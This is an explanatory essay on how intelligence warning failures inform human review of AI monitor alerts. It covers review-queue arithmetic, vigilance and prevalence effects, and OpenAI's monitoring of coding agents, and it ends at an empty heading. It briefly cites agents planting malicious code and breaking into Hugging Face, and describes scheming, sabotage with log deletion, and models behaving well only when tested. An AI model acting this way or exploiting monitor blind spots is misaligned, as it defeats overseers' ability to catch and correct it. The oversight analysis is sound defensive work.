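# Lessons from intelligence warning failures for overseeing AI with few expert reviewers

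## What a warning failure is and how AI outputs are reviewed

A warning failure is a harmful event that an organisation did not prepare for even though it had, or could have had, signs that it was coming. The idea comes from the study of intelligence services, and the best-known cases are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the summer of 2001, the United States government had a memo about suspicious people at Arizona flight schools, intelligence that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and repeated classified reports pointing to a plot. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, lists these signs in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026).

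Organisations that run AI systems now face a similar problem. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It leaves a record of its work that is often longer than anyone wants to read. Other software scans these records for danger and passes a few to people. Nearly all are harmless, and the rare dangerous one can look much like the rest.

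An organisation can fail at warning even when nobody overlooked anything. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025) reviews a book of the same title, a collection of sixteen case studies edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School. The editors treat warning as a joint job in which the intelligence service has to detect a threat, make sense of it and alert the decision-makers, who then have to respond. They call it a Type A failure when the service does not detect and communicate the threat, and a Type B failure when policymakers receive the warning but do not act on it. Whom to blame is often debatable. Henry Kissinger reportedly once complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me", which puts the burden on the analyst. Grønning and Stenslie think an intelligence service has only a limited duty to persuade.

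Warnings also differ in how specific they are. Strategic warning is the knowledge that a danger exists, and tactical warning adds when, where and how. Decision-makers tend to ask for more strategic warning, but the scholar Erik Dahl has argued that detailed tactical warning is what prevents attacks, provided that someone is willing to listen. Proctor finds nothing in the sixteen cases to contradict him, though the Bergen AS affair complicates the picture. When a Russia-connected firm tried to buy a company, the government could intervene because earlier, general warnings about such purchases had led to a law that allowed it to.

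In AI oversight, "models of this type sometimes cheat on tests" would be a strategic warning, and "this agent copied a password file two minutes ago" would be a tactical one. An alert about a particular run is tactical almost by definition, which is a good starting point according to Dahl's argument. The Bergen case suggests that strategic warning still matters, because someone has to decide in advance what the software should look for and who may shut an agent down.

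### The warning chain

Between the first sign and the final action lie six steps, and a warning can disappear at any of them.

1. **Collection** produces the raw record: intercepted messages, informants' reports, photographs. A sign that nobody collects is out of reach for everyone further along.
2. **Triage** is deciding which items people read first, later or never.
3. **Reading** means that a person with the right knowledge actually goes through the item.
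4. **Interpretation** is working out what it means, usually by setting it beside other items, which may sit in another office.
5. **Escalation** is passing a concern to someone with the authority to stop or change what is happening.
6. **Decision** is what that person then does, including nothing.

Type A failures happen in the first five steps and Type B failures in the last. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, placed the 2001 failure mostly around interpretation. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) includes his remark that most commissioners felt the attack would have been prevented if the FBI, the CIA and the other agencies had been talking to each other. Congress acted on that diagnosis in 2004 and wrote into law a National Counterterrorism Center to pool what the agencies knew.

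Losses along the chain multiply. If each of the six steps passes on nine in ten real warnings, and the losses are independent, then about 53% of real warnings (0.9 to the sixth power) end in action, even though nobody is doing badly. The early losses are the hardest to notice because a decision-maker has no way of knowing what triage threw out.

### The path of an AI output

The corresponding path for an AI system starts with a transcript, the record of what the system was asked, reasoned, wrote and did in one run. A monitor, an automated system that is often a language model, scores the transcript for danger and flags it as needing attention if the score is high enough. A reviewer, a person with the expertise to judge whether the danger is real, reads the flagged transcript. A responder, who in a small organisation may also be the reviewer, can then stop the run, withdraw the system's access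 or call in others.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a real company's version of the middle of this path, with four automated layers before any human response. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that analyze the numbers inside a model as it runs, rather than the text it writes. The layers above it are a model that reviews the transcript, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. Machines therefore do most of the triage and much of the reading and interpretation, steps for which intelligence services employ many analysts.

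Two groups of OpenAI staff review alerts from the company's monitoring of its internal coding agents, a Safety Oversight team and a Security Incident Response and Investigation team, according to IT Brief UK's coverage of an account OpenAI gave in March 2026. Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and went to people, and many of these came from OpenAI staff attacking the system to test it. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan against its developer.

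A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, a manageable load because the monitor filtered out everything else. If a reader needed ten minutes for each transcript, reading all twenty million would take roughly 3.3 million hours, or 4,000 people working full time for five months. No company has that many people who can tell a clever bug fix from subtle sabotage. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. That is some evidence that the filter works, though it covers only cases that a person had already noticed.

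The other reason reviewers are few is that the work requires expertise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person who approves an agent's actions has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, goals and previous actions. Even experts rely too heavily on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer supervises an agent writing in an unfamiliar language. Long use of such systems may also erode the skills a reviewer needs, and newcomers who learn a job with an agent may never acquire them. Outside the AI companies there is often no review team, only a user who approves one permission request after another and gradually stops reading them. This habit is known as approval fatigue.

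### Rates and biases

Seven terms are common in discussions of how well such a system works. A hypothetical monitor illustrates the first four. It scans one million transcripts, ten of them dangerous, and flags nine of the ten along with 1,000 harmless ones.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all items that are truly dangerous | Ten transcripts in a million are dangerous, a base rate of 0.001%. |
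| Hit rate | The share of truly dangerous items that a monitor or reviewer catches | The monitor flags nine of the ten, a hit rate of 90%. |
| False alarm rate | The share of harmless items that get a flag by mistake | The monitor flags 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless transcripts, a rate of about 0.1%. |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are truly dangerous | Nine of the 1,009 flagged transcripts are dangerous, a precision of about 0.9%. |
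| Anchoring | Judging later evidence too close to a first estimate or explanation | A reviewer who took one deleted log for a bug puts the next three deletions down to the same bug. |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own check of the evidence | A reviewer closes a case because the monitor gave it a low score, without opening the transcript. |
| Structured analytic technique | A written, step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased | In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst scores each piece of evidence against several explanations at once. |

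Of the four rates, only precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. If the same monitor is run on a million transcripts of which 1,000 are dangerous, it will flag 900 of those and about 999 harmless ones, for a precision of 47%, although the monitor itself is no better than before. A developer who tests a monitor on a collection rich in dangerous examples will therefore overestimate how much of the reviewers' queue will be dangerous.

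The two biases can also work together. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so a score at the top of the page can serve as the anchor.

### What carries over and what does not

Counterterrorism analysts and AI reviewers are most alike in that both look for something rare. Either can work for months without seeing a true case. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

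Warning signs are also ambiguous in both fields, because behavior that could signal a threat, such as a foreigner taking flying lessons or an agent deleting a file, is usually innocent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it can be impossible in practice to determine even why an agent chose a certain tool, and that the reasoning an agent writes down may not reflect what drove its actions. After a disaster the same signs look obvious, which makes past failures hard to study fairly.

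Pressure to carry on can also cause a warning to fail. Easterly observes that institutions discount evidence when acting on it seems costly or alarmist, and gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at a NASA contractor had warned that cold weather could damage the shuttle's O-ring seals. An AI company with a release date and several rivals faces similar pressure. A reviewer who halts a run that turns out to be harmless causes a visible delay, while letting a doubtful run continue usually does no harm, though in a rare case it will.

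Intelligence warning and AI oversight differ most in how information is collected. An intelligence service gathers fragments about people who are trying to hide, whereas an AI developer can log nearly everything that happens on its own machines. Governments lack this advantage because they depend on what companies choose or have to tell them about their AI systems.

Developers can also rerun a case by giving a model the same task a hundred times and changing one detail each time. Nobody can rerun the summer of 2001 to see what would have happened if one memo had gone to a different person. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, among the company's methods. Developers can check reviewers in much the same way with a seeded test, in which they place known dangerous items in the queue and measure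 the hit rate, the share that reviewers catch. The weakness of rerunning cases is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will produce misleadingly reassuring results.

Two differences from intelligence work put AI oversight at a disadvantage. The first is that a monitor built from a language model may share the blind spots of the model it watches, particularly if both come from the same developer and learned from similar data, so a disguise that fools one may fool the other. Human analysts have shared assumptions too, but they were never near-copies of the people they watched. The second is the volume and speed of AI output. An agent can finish doing harm before a reviewer has opened the transcript. AI News reports that OpenAI's long-term plan is for the monitor to check actions before the agent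 carries them out, which would leave human reviewers even less time.

### Who draws the comparison, and who doubts it

Easterly's article revived the phrase "blinking red", which George Tenet, the CIA director in 2001, used to describe the warnings before the September 11 attacks. The article first appeared in *The New York Times* in late August 2026. The Oman Observer reprint of 25 August has no byline, but Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, attributes a quoted passage to Easterly and names the original newspaper. Easterly argues that signs of danger are often visible, but that people lack the ability to assemble them into a picture strong enough to prompt action. Recent signs include an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face, which CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore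 AI's Warning Shot* (2026) also treats as a warning. Easterly proposes a council of AI companies and security officials that would meet weekly to consider the most dangerous plausible explanation for the latest signals, and would report to a single accountable official in the White House.

Others made the comparison within days. The House committee's review, dated 31 August, quotes testimony by Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, that AI resembles the threat of 2001 because it is outpacing institutions and because the most important data sit in private companies. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) summed up the committee's message as a warning that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could end in a disaster akin to 9/11. The Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Are Tech Outages a Warning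 of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026) invokes Pearl Harbor in discussing how AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. All of these concern how governments should anticipate dangers from AI. The comparison arguably better fits the narrower problem of reading flagged transcripts each day, because the signs there are specific and already on file.

Sean Lawson, who has written a book on exaggerated fears of cyberattack, thinks American officials had too much imagination before the September 11 attacks, rather than too little, as is usually said. In the late 1990s, he says, they worried about so many exotic threats, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological terrorism, that they did not know which to concentrate on. Lawson spent the summer of 1999 as an intern compiling reports on such incidents, many of them involving Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin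 in the Tokyo subway but failed in its attempts at biological weapons. He argues that talk of AI catastrophe is the same kind of distraction.

This is a serious objection to some strategic warnings, but it is weaker against a log entry showing that an agent did something it had no permission to do. It still applies to triage, because each new scenario that a worried official or engineer adds to a monitor's list will produce more false alarms for the same few reviewers to read.

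## Whether the missed signals could have been seen in time

Lawson's complaint that officials before 2001 had too many threats in view resembles the best-known explanation of why Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 surprised the United States. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the United States had the relevant information but could not distinguish it from irrelevant information. Scholars still disagree about whether anyone could have told the two apart in time. The answer affects how an organisation should judge its reviewers after an accident and what it should change.

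### Who held which signs in 1941

The richest American source of intelligence was Magic, the code name for the Japanese diplomatic messages that the Army and Navy intercepted and decoded. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of the congressional investigation written by the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, is a convenient guide to what came in and who saw it. The two commanders who matter most are Admiral Husband Kimmel, who led the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who led the Army in Hawaii.

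| Sign | Who had it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report on ships in the harbour | Army and Navy intelligence in Washington | Translators finished the message of 15 November on 3 December. Nobody sent the messages to Hawaii. |
| Orders to Japanese diplomats to destroy codes and papers | Washington, then Kimmel, who received four reports between 3 and 6 December | Kimmel did not think them vital and did not tell Short. |
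| New radio call signs for Japanese warships on 1 December, one month after the last change instead of the usual six | Kimmel | He kept to the existing estimate of where the ships were. |
| No reliable information on four Japanese aircraft carriers | Kimmel, from 2 December | He accepted that they were probably in home waters. |
| A phone call between a member of the Mori family in Honolulu and someone in Japan, about flights, searchlights and ships | The FBI, intelligence officers in Hawaii, and Short on the evening of 6 December | Short saw nothing to get excited about. Kimmel did not see the transcript until after the attack. |
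| A Japanese submarine close to the harbour | The Navy, early on 7 December | The Navy attacked it, but the base did not go on alert. |
| Aircraft on radar more than 130 miles out | The Army, the same morning | Nobody used the warning. |

Short later said that the code burning was "the one thing that would have affected me more than any other matter". His assistant intelligence officer had heard about it from the Navy around 3 December, but investigators disagreed about whether the news had reached Short.

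Much of the failure came from unchecked assumptions. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army would put its radar, guns and fighters on alert. In Washington, two senior admirals wrongly thought for more than six months that Kimmel was receiving Magic. Nobody kept a record of who had read which message, so investigators could not determine this afterwards.

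The congressional committee concluded that Kimmel and Short had enough information to make a correct estimate, and that officers in Washington and Hawaii had lacked imagination. This is a little unfair, because officers in Hawaii had imagined such an attack months earlier. In February 1941 Kimmel wrote to his superior that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, and in March the commanders of the air forces in Hawaii described one, by air and without warning from intelligence. By December, however, nobody believed that it was about to happen.

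### Three explanations of the surprise

Wohlstetter used "signal" for a clue to the enemy's intentions and "noise" for the irrelevant information around it. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, quotes her judgement that the United States had never before had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. But no single person or agency had all the signals at once, and a vast number of signals from the war in Europe also needed attention. Officials could list the British and Dutch territories that Japan might attack, yet none of their last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor. Other intelligence suggested that the target might be Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*.

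Wohlstetter also observed that people paid most attention to signals that fitted their expectations. No attack had followed the alerts in June, July and October 1941. The few people allowed to read Magic saw each message briefly, had no time to review the material critically, and assumed that the other readers had drawn the same conclusion. She blamed the failure on "a plethora of irrelevant" signals and concluded that military plans have to work without certainty. Kirkpatrick thought this too gloomy, arguing that postwar reforms had substantially eliminated many of the weaknesses she described. The surprise attacks of 1973 and 2001 suggest that he was too optimistic.

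The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that reform could do so much. He argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that evidence is ambiguous, that analysts are ambivalent about it, and that reforms weaken over time. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The usual remedies either take more of leaders' time than they can spare or solve one problem by creating another. For example, a rule against relying too heavily on finished analysis would encourage relying too heavily on raw reports, and vice versa. Before the October 1973 war, decision-makers disregarded warning signs because finished analysis played down the danger. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, they concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis.

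Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year he denied worried colleagues' predictions of war, and he was "only wrong twice". He was right about 96% of the time, but his forecasts were worthless as warnings because he missed both wars. Conversely, a good warning can turn out false if the attacker calls off the attack because the target has gone on alert, and the analyst then loses credibility.

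Betts's argument is strong against anyone who promises to end surprise. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on reducing surprise, because failure is inevitable both for a service that misses one attack in ten and for one that misses nine in ten. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work: accurate signals are always somewhere in the intelligence system before a significant failure, yet failures will keep happening.

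Erik Dahl rejects the idea that attacks succeed because warnings get lost in noise. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares failures with successes and ranks tactical warning and a willing listener above imagination and better analysis. His natural comparison for Pearl Harbor is the Battle of Midway, six months later. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how Navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort could by then read part of the Japanese naval code JN-25 and worked out that Midway Island was the target. They had gained a new source that revealed the location, rather than learning to sift the old material better.

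This is a good argument against Wohlstetter. Even with the noise removed, the signs from before 7 December pointed to a war starting soon, but not to an air raid on Hawaii on a Sunday morning. The submarine and the radar contact were precise enough, but they came too late for commanders who were not ready to act. Dahl's second condition, receptivity, covers that case. But receptivity is hard to judge without knowing the outcome, because a commander who scrambles fighters seems receptive if the warning was true and jumpy if it was false.

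### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it really was. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the agency's analyst Richards Heuer, has a chapter on how this bias distorts the evaluation of intelligence reporting. The Pearl Harbor investigators acknowledged that the revealing items seemed more significant after the attack than they had before it, but still found that the commanders should have understood them.

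The messages about ships in harbour, for example, look more like target preparation after the attack than they did in 1941, when Japanese consulates routinely reported on American ships and bases. Japan was also investigating naval installations at Seattle, Bremerton, Long Beach, San Diego, Panama and Manila, most of which it never bombed. When Americans questioned Japanese officers after the war, the officers did not list the Honolulu consulate's berthing plan among the information that the attacking force had used. The committee conceded that nobody could have concluded from these messages that Japan was planning to bomb the harbour, although it thought that Kimmel and Short should have received them.

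A related problem is selection on the outcome, or choosing cases because of how they ended. Investigators study the months before a disaster and seldom open the files from months in which nothing happened. Proctor notes a complaint by the scholars Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph that most case studies of intelligence concern failures, with Pearl Harbor and 9/11 the most popular. Wohlstetter looked beyond failure in her later *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), which compared the attack with the Cuban missile crisis, but that comparison still left out the months in which nothing happened.

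Suppose a country suffers three surprise attacks in ten years, and its enemy changed its radio codes in the month before each one. The other 117 months were quiet. How well a code change predicts an attack depends entirely on how often the enemy also changed codes in those quiet months.

| Quiet months with a code change | All months with a code change | Chance that a code change precedes an attack |
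|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 39 | 42 | 7% |
| 117 | 120 | 2.5%, the same as in any month |

The enemy changed its codes in all four situations. An investigator who reads only the three attack files will find a code change in each one and conclude that someone must have missed it.

Combining signs can help, which is the sound idea behind "connecting the dots". If a second sign also precedes every attack and appears independently in a third of quiet months, as the code change does in the table's third row, the two will coincide in about 13 quiet months. The chance of an attack is then 19% when both appear, up from 7% with the first sign alone. But real signs are rarely independent. Code burning, new call signs and busier spies all become more common as war approaches, so together they were better evidence that war was coming than of where it would start. An investigator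 who already knows when the attack came can also nearly always find some combination of signs that occurred only in that month.

A weak sign may still deserve a response. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as a decision problem in which an analyst updates the probability of each scenario as signals arrive, and chooses between raising the alarm and waiting to learn more. A 7% chance of attack would not justify a war, but it could easily justify a few extra patrol flights. The case against the commanders of 1941 is therefore stronger for taking too few precautions than for failing to foresee the attack.

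### A test on diplomatic cables

Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tried to count what happened in the quiet periods. They used declassified State Department cables about Iran and Afghanistan, from 1973 until the crises of 1979, when the revolution that overthrew the Shah and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan surprised the US government. After removing duplicates and unreadable items, they had about 31,300 cables on Iran and 14,200 on Afghanistan. For comparison, they used the calm years from 1973 to the mid-1970s, which they counted as a success because American intelligence had rightly issued no warning.

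A language model converted each cable into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar texts placed close together. The researchers then looked for signals by searching for outliers, cables that were unlike the others from the same 90 days. They reduced each embedding to five numbers and used an algorithm that groups neighbouring cables and labels the rest as outliers. The number of outliers depends on the algorithm's settings, so they tried nine combinations and kept the cables that were outliers in at least three.

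To test whether anyone could have pieced the signals together, they calculated the average position of all the cables in each 30-day period and how widely the cables were spread. They then used a second algorithm to find change-points, moments when the average or the spread shifted abruptly, and ran it at three levels of strictness.

Outliers appeared throughout the period, slightly more often in the first half, and did not cluster before the crises. An Iranian outlier from 1978 reported that Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who went on to lead the revolution, was acquiring arms from Libya, which looks like a clear signal now. But outliers from 1973 and 1976 described student protests and labour unrest that came to nothing. Change-points became more common as the crises approached, starting in late 1977 for Iran, but the shifts were no larger than earlier ones. Kern and colleagues conclude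 that analysts faced a steady flow of ambiguous reports, with no surge of clear warnings.

The researchers present this as a challenge to what Wirtz has called the "First Law of Intelligence Failure", the claim that signs are always there beforehand. That seems slightly wrong, because unusual and relevant cables did exist before both events, so the law is still literally true. The finding instead weakens the inference people usually draw from the law, that someone should have recognised the signs because they existed.

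The study has serious limits, most of which it acknowledges. It includes no significance tests, because nobody can date the point at which success became failure. It uses only one channel of diplomatic reporting, while analysts at the time also had secret intelligence. Its method measures how unusual a cable is but cannot measure its importance. One strong outlier, for example, concerned the trade in dried apricots. Many of the outliers close to the invasion of Afghanistan were optimistic about Soviet restraint, so the number of outliers does not show how many warnings there were.

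The comparison years are also less clear-cut than they look. In 1974 and 1975, outlier cables pointed to instability under Afghanistan's president, Mohammed Daoud, and to growing Soviet influence over his army. Kern and colleagues consider the lack of an alarm reasonable because the regime survived the mid-1970s. But Daoud died in a communist coup in April 1978. Although those cables were false alarms over one year, they were fairly good strategic warnings over four.

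Some scholars think the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was not an intelligence failure. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett for the view that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the invasion, but leaders did not recognise it because they were pursuing other policies. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, also thought analysts had foreseen the growing Soviet involvement, but he acknowledged that they had expected a gradual intervention rather than a full-scale one.

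Some of what analysts needed to know may not have existed until very late, because the Soviet leadership decided to invade Afghanistan only in December 1979. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure*, David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, distinguishes secrets, which an adversary knows and hides, from mysteries, which the adversary has not yet decided. A good enough spy could obtain a secret, but no spy can steal a decision that hasn't been made.

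### Counting the harmless runs

Before calling a sign missed, investigators of an AI incident should ask how often the same sign appeared without harm. Suppose an agent sabotages some code, and its transcript shows that it deleted a log file an hour earlier. The developer searches 200,000 comparable runs for deleted logs. If 6,000 runs contain one, a reviewer spending ten minutes on each would have needed 1,000 hours, and it is unreasonable to say that the team overlooked an obvious warning. If only 12 runs contain one, the review would have taken two hours, and the criticism is fair. Intelligence historians can rarely make this calculation, but a developer with stored transcripts can make it in an afternoon.

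Whether a missed sign could have been seen in time depends on how the investigator describes it. A reviewer could have searched beforehand for "deleted a log file", but "covered its tracks" already assumes wrongdoing, so it will match very few harmless runs. The investigator should also fix the time window before counting, since the Daoud cables change from false alarms to warnings when the window grows. A flag that appears seconds before the damage comes too late for a more attentive reviewer to help, as did the radar contact off Oahu. The remedy is a faster way to stop the agent.

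Omand's distinction also applies here. An agent that comes across a forbidden shortcut halfway through a task may not have planned to use it before then. If so, the earlier part of the transcript contains no sign of such a plan.

A developer can still act when the count is high. If thousands of harmless runs delete logs, people cannot read them all, but software could keep a copy of every log. That precaution would take few resources, as extra patrols would have in 1941. Some runs in the harmless column may also contain undiscovered sabotage, so a developer who relies on the count needs an expert to read a random sample of the runs in that column.

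## How rare cases and false alarms exhaust a small review team

An expert who reads a random sample of harmless runs has less time for the runs the monitor flags, and few review teams have time to spare. Most flagged runs will be harmless too, because dangerous cases are so rare. Simple arithmetic shows that this can be a serious problem even with a good monitor and tireless reviewers. In practice, reviewers get tired, and they get worse at finding things they seldom see.

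### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a monitor scans N transcripts. With a base rate b, N × b of them are dangerous and N × (1 − b) are harmless. If the monitor has a hit rate h and a false alarm rate f, reviewers receive N × b × h true flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

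When false flags greatly outnumber true ones, precision is close to b × h / f, where b is the share of transcripts that are dangerous, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% then improves precision by only about 11%, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth improves it almost tenfold. For half of all flags to be real, f has to be about as small as b × h. If one transcript in 100,000 is dangerous and the hit rate is 90%, that means one false alarm in about 111,000 harmless transcripts.

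The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a day, ten of which are dangerous. The company can use either a sensitive monitor, with the same rates as the earlier hypothetical one, or a strict monitor, which catches fewer dangerous transcripts but raises fewer false alarms. Its reviewers can read 100 flagged transcripts a day, which they pick at random, and they recognise 70% of the dangerous ones they read.

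| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| True flags a day | 9 | 6 |
| False flags a day | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Share of flags the team reads | 10% | 94% |
| Dangerous transcripts the team opens | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Dangerous transcripts the team recognises | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Share of the ten that the team catches | 6% | 40% |

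The strict monitor misses four of the ten dangerous transcripts and the sensitive one misses only one, but the team never opens about eight of the nine that the sensitive monitor flags. As long as there are more flags than the team can read, the number of dangerous transcripts the team catches is the number of flags it reads, times precision, times the share of dangerous transcripts it recognises when it reads them. A higher hit rate then helps only through its small effect on precision. Once the team can read every flag, the hit rate limits the catch instead of precision.

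Random reading is a pessimistic assumption, since most monitors produce a score and a sensible team reads the highest-scoring transcripts first. If the sensitive monitor ranked all nine true flags among its top 100, the team would catch 63% of the dangerous cases. The sensitive monitor would need to rank between five and six of them that high to match the strict monitor. If the strict monitor is the same software with a higher threshold, its queue is the top of the sensitive monitor's ranked list, and the two perform about equally well. Ranking helps little when dangerous transcripts score barely above the threshold, which might happen with well-disguised sabotage. Ranking also tempts reviewers to defer to the score.

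Hiring more reviewers helps the sensitive monitor, but slowly. At ten minutes per transcript, 100 flags take about 17 hours to read, the work of two or three people. Doubling the team raises the share of cases caught from 6% to 12% with the sensitive monitor, and from 40% to 42% with the strict one, which then has no flags left to review. The sensitive monitor catches more than the strict one only when the team can read more than about 670 flags a day, which takes 14 people reading for eight hours each. With 21 people, the team could read every flag from the sensitive monitor and would catch 63%.

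If the team added a detector for one more kind of misbehaviour, and it wrongly flagged 0.01% of the same million transcripts, it would add 100 false flags a day, as many as the team can read.

OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents sends people at most one in 20,000 of the conversations it scans, a smaller share than either of these hypothetical monitors does. The number of alerts doesn't show how many dangerous runs stayed below the threshold.

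### Attention during a long watch

The example assumes that reviewers judge the ninetieth transcript of the day as well as the third. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this since 1943, when Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he built. Observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

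Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in attention. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A manager who responds to a missed flag by telling everyone to be more careful is relying on a method that failed in Mackworth's tests.

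Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else, from their criterion, how much evidence they want before reporting one. In experiments published in 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate take seriously a third possibility, that people stop paying attention for a while, which can look like a mixture of the other two. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies tie the decline more consistently to reluctance and lapses in attention than to lost sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open problem after more than 75 years of work.

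The dispute has some practical importance for a review team. A reviewer whose criterion for reporting has become stricter still notices the deleted log file but no longer thinks it worth reporting. Written rules about what to report might help with that, but they would not help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention.

### Missing what is rare

Mackworth's observers had to catch a signal that vanished at once, whereas a transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it. In this respect, reviewing transcripts is closer to reading X-rays. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and screening, and reports a base rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

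Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first to test in the laboratory how such low rates affect visual search, using an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Other researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms.

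Expertise does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and US airport screeners also showed it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates in real work as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Some of those misses would have happened at any base rate, and the figures don't show how many because they come without a comparison to the same professionals searching for common targets.

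People who rarely find anything become quicker and more willing to say that nothing is there. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, their hit rate and false alarm rate both fall, and they look at fewer objects in each image. Part of the effect can come from a motor bias, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, in which observers press the "absent" key before they have finished looking. Mind wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 members of the public and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

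For a review team, the prevalence that matters is the share of dangerous items in its queue, rather than in all traffic. Precision therefore affects both how many dangerous items the team has time to open and how many of those it recognises. In the worked example, the sensitive monitor's queue is 0.9% dangerous, close to the rarest condition in Wolfe's experiment, where participants found 70% of the targets. The strict monitor's queue is 5.7% dangerous. If this raised recognition from 70% to 80%, the team would catch 45% of the dangerous cases instead of 40%.

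The size of the effect for transcripts is a guess, because these experiments used pictures that people search in seconds. A reviewer who reads a transcript for ten minutes has more time to reconsider but also more opportunity to skim.

### Overload among intelligence analysts

Histories of Pearl Harbor and the Iranian revolution describe overload mainly in terms of volume and delay, such as the late translation of Japanese messages in 1941. The State Department cables on Iran that Kern and colleagues analysed averaged little more than a dozen a day. One desk officer could have read them, but they were only one of several channels.

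Such records show how much arrived and how late somebody dealt with it, but not whether an analyst overlooks more in the second hour than in the first, or more when one report in 1,000 matters than when one in ten does. Mackworth and Wolfe measured this in people doing other work, so applying their results to intelligence is an inference. It seems reasonable for a watch officer who scans incoming traffic for something alarming, but it is weaker for an analyst who has followed one country for years, because that job depends more on memory and interpretation than on spotting a target.

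### A model of a tiring reviewer

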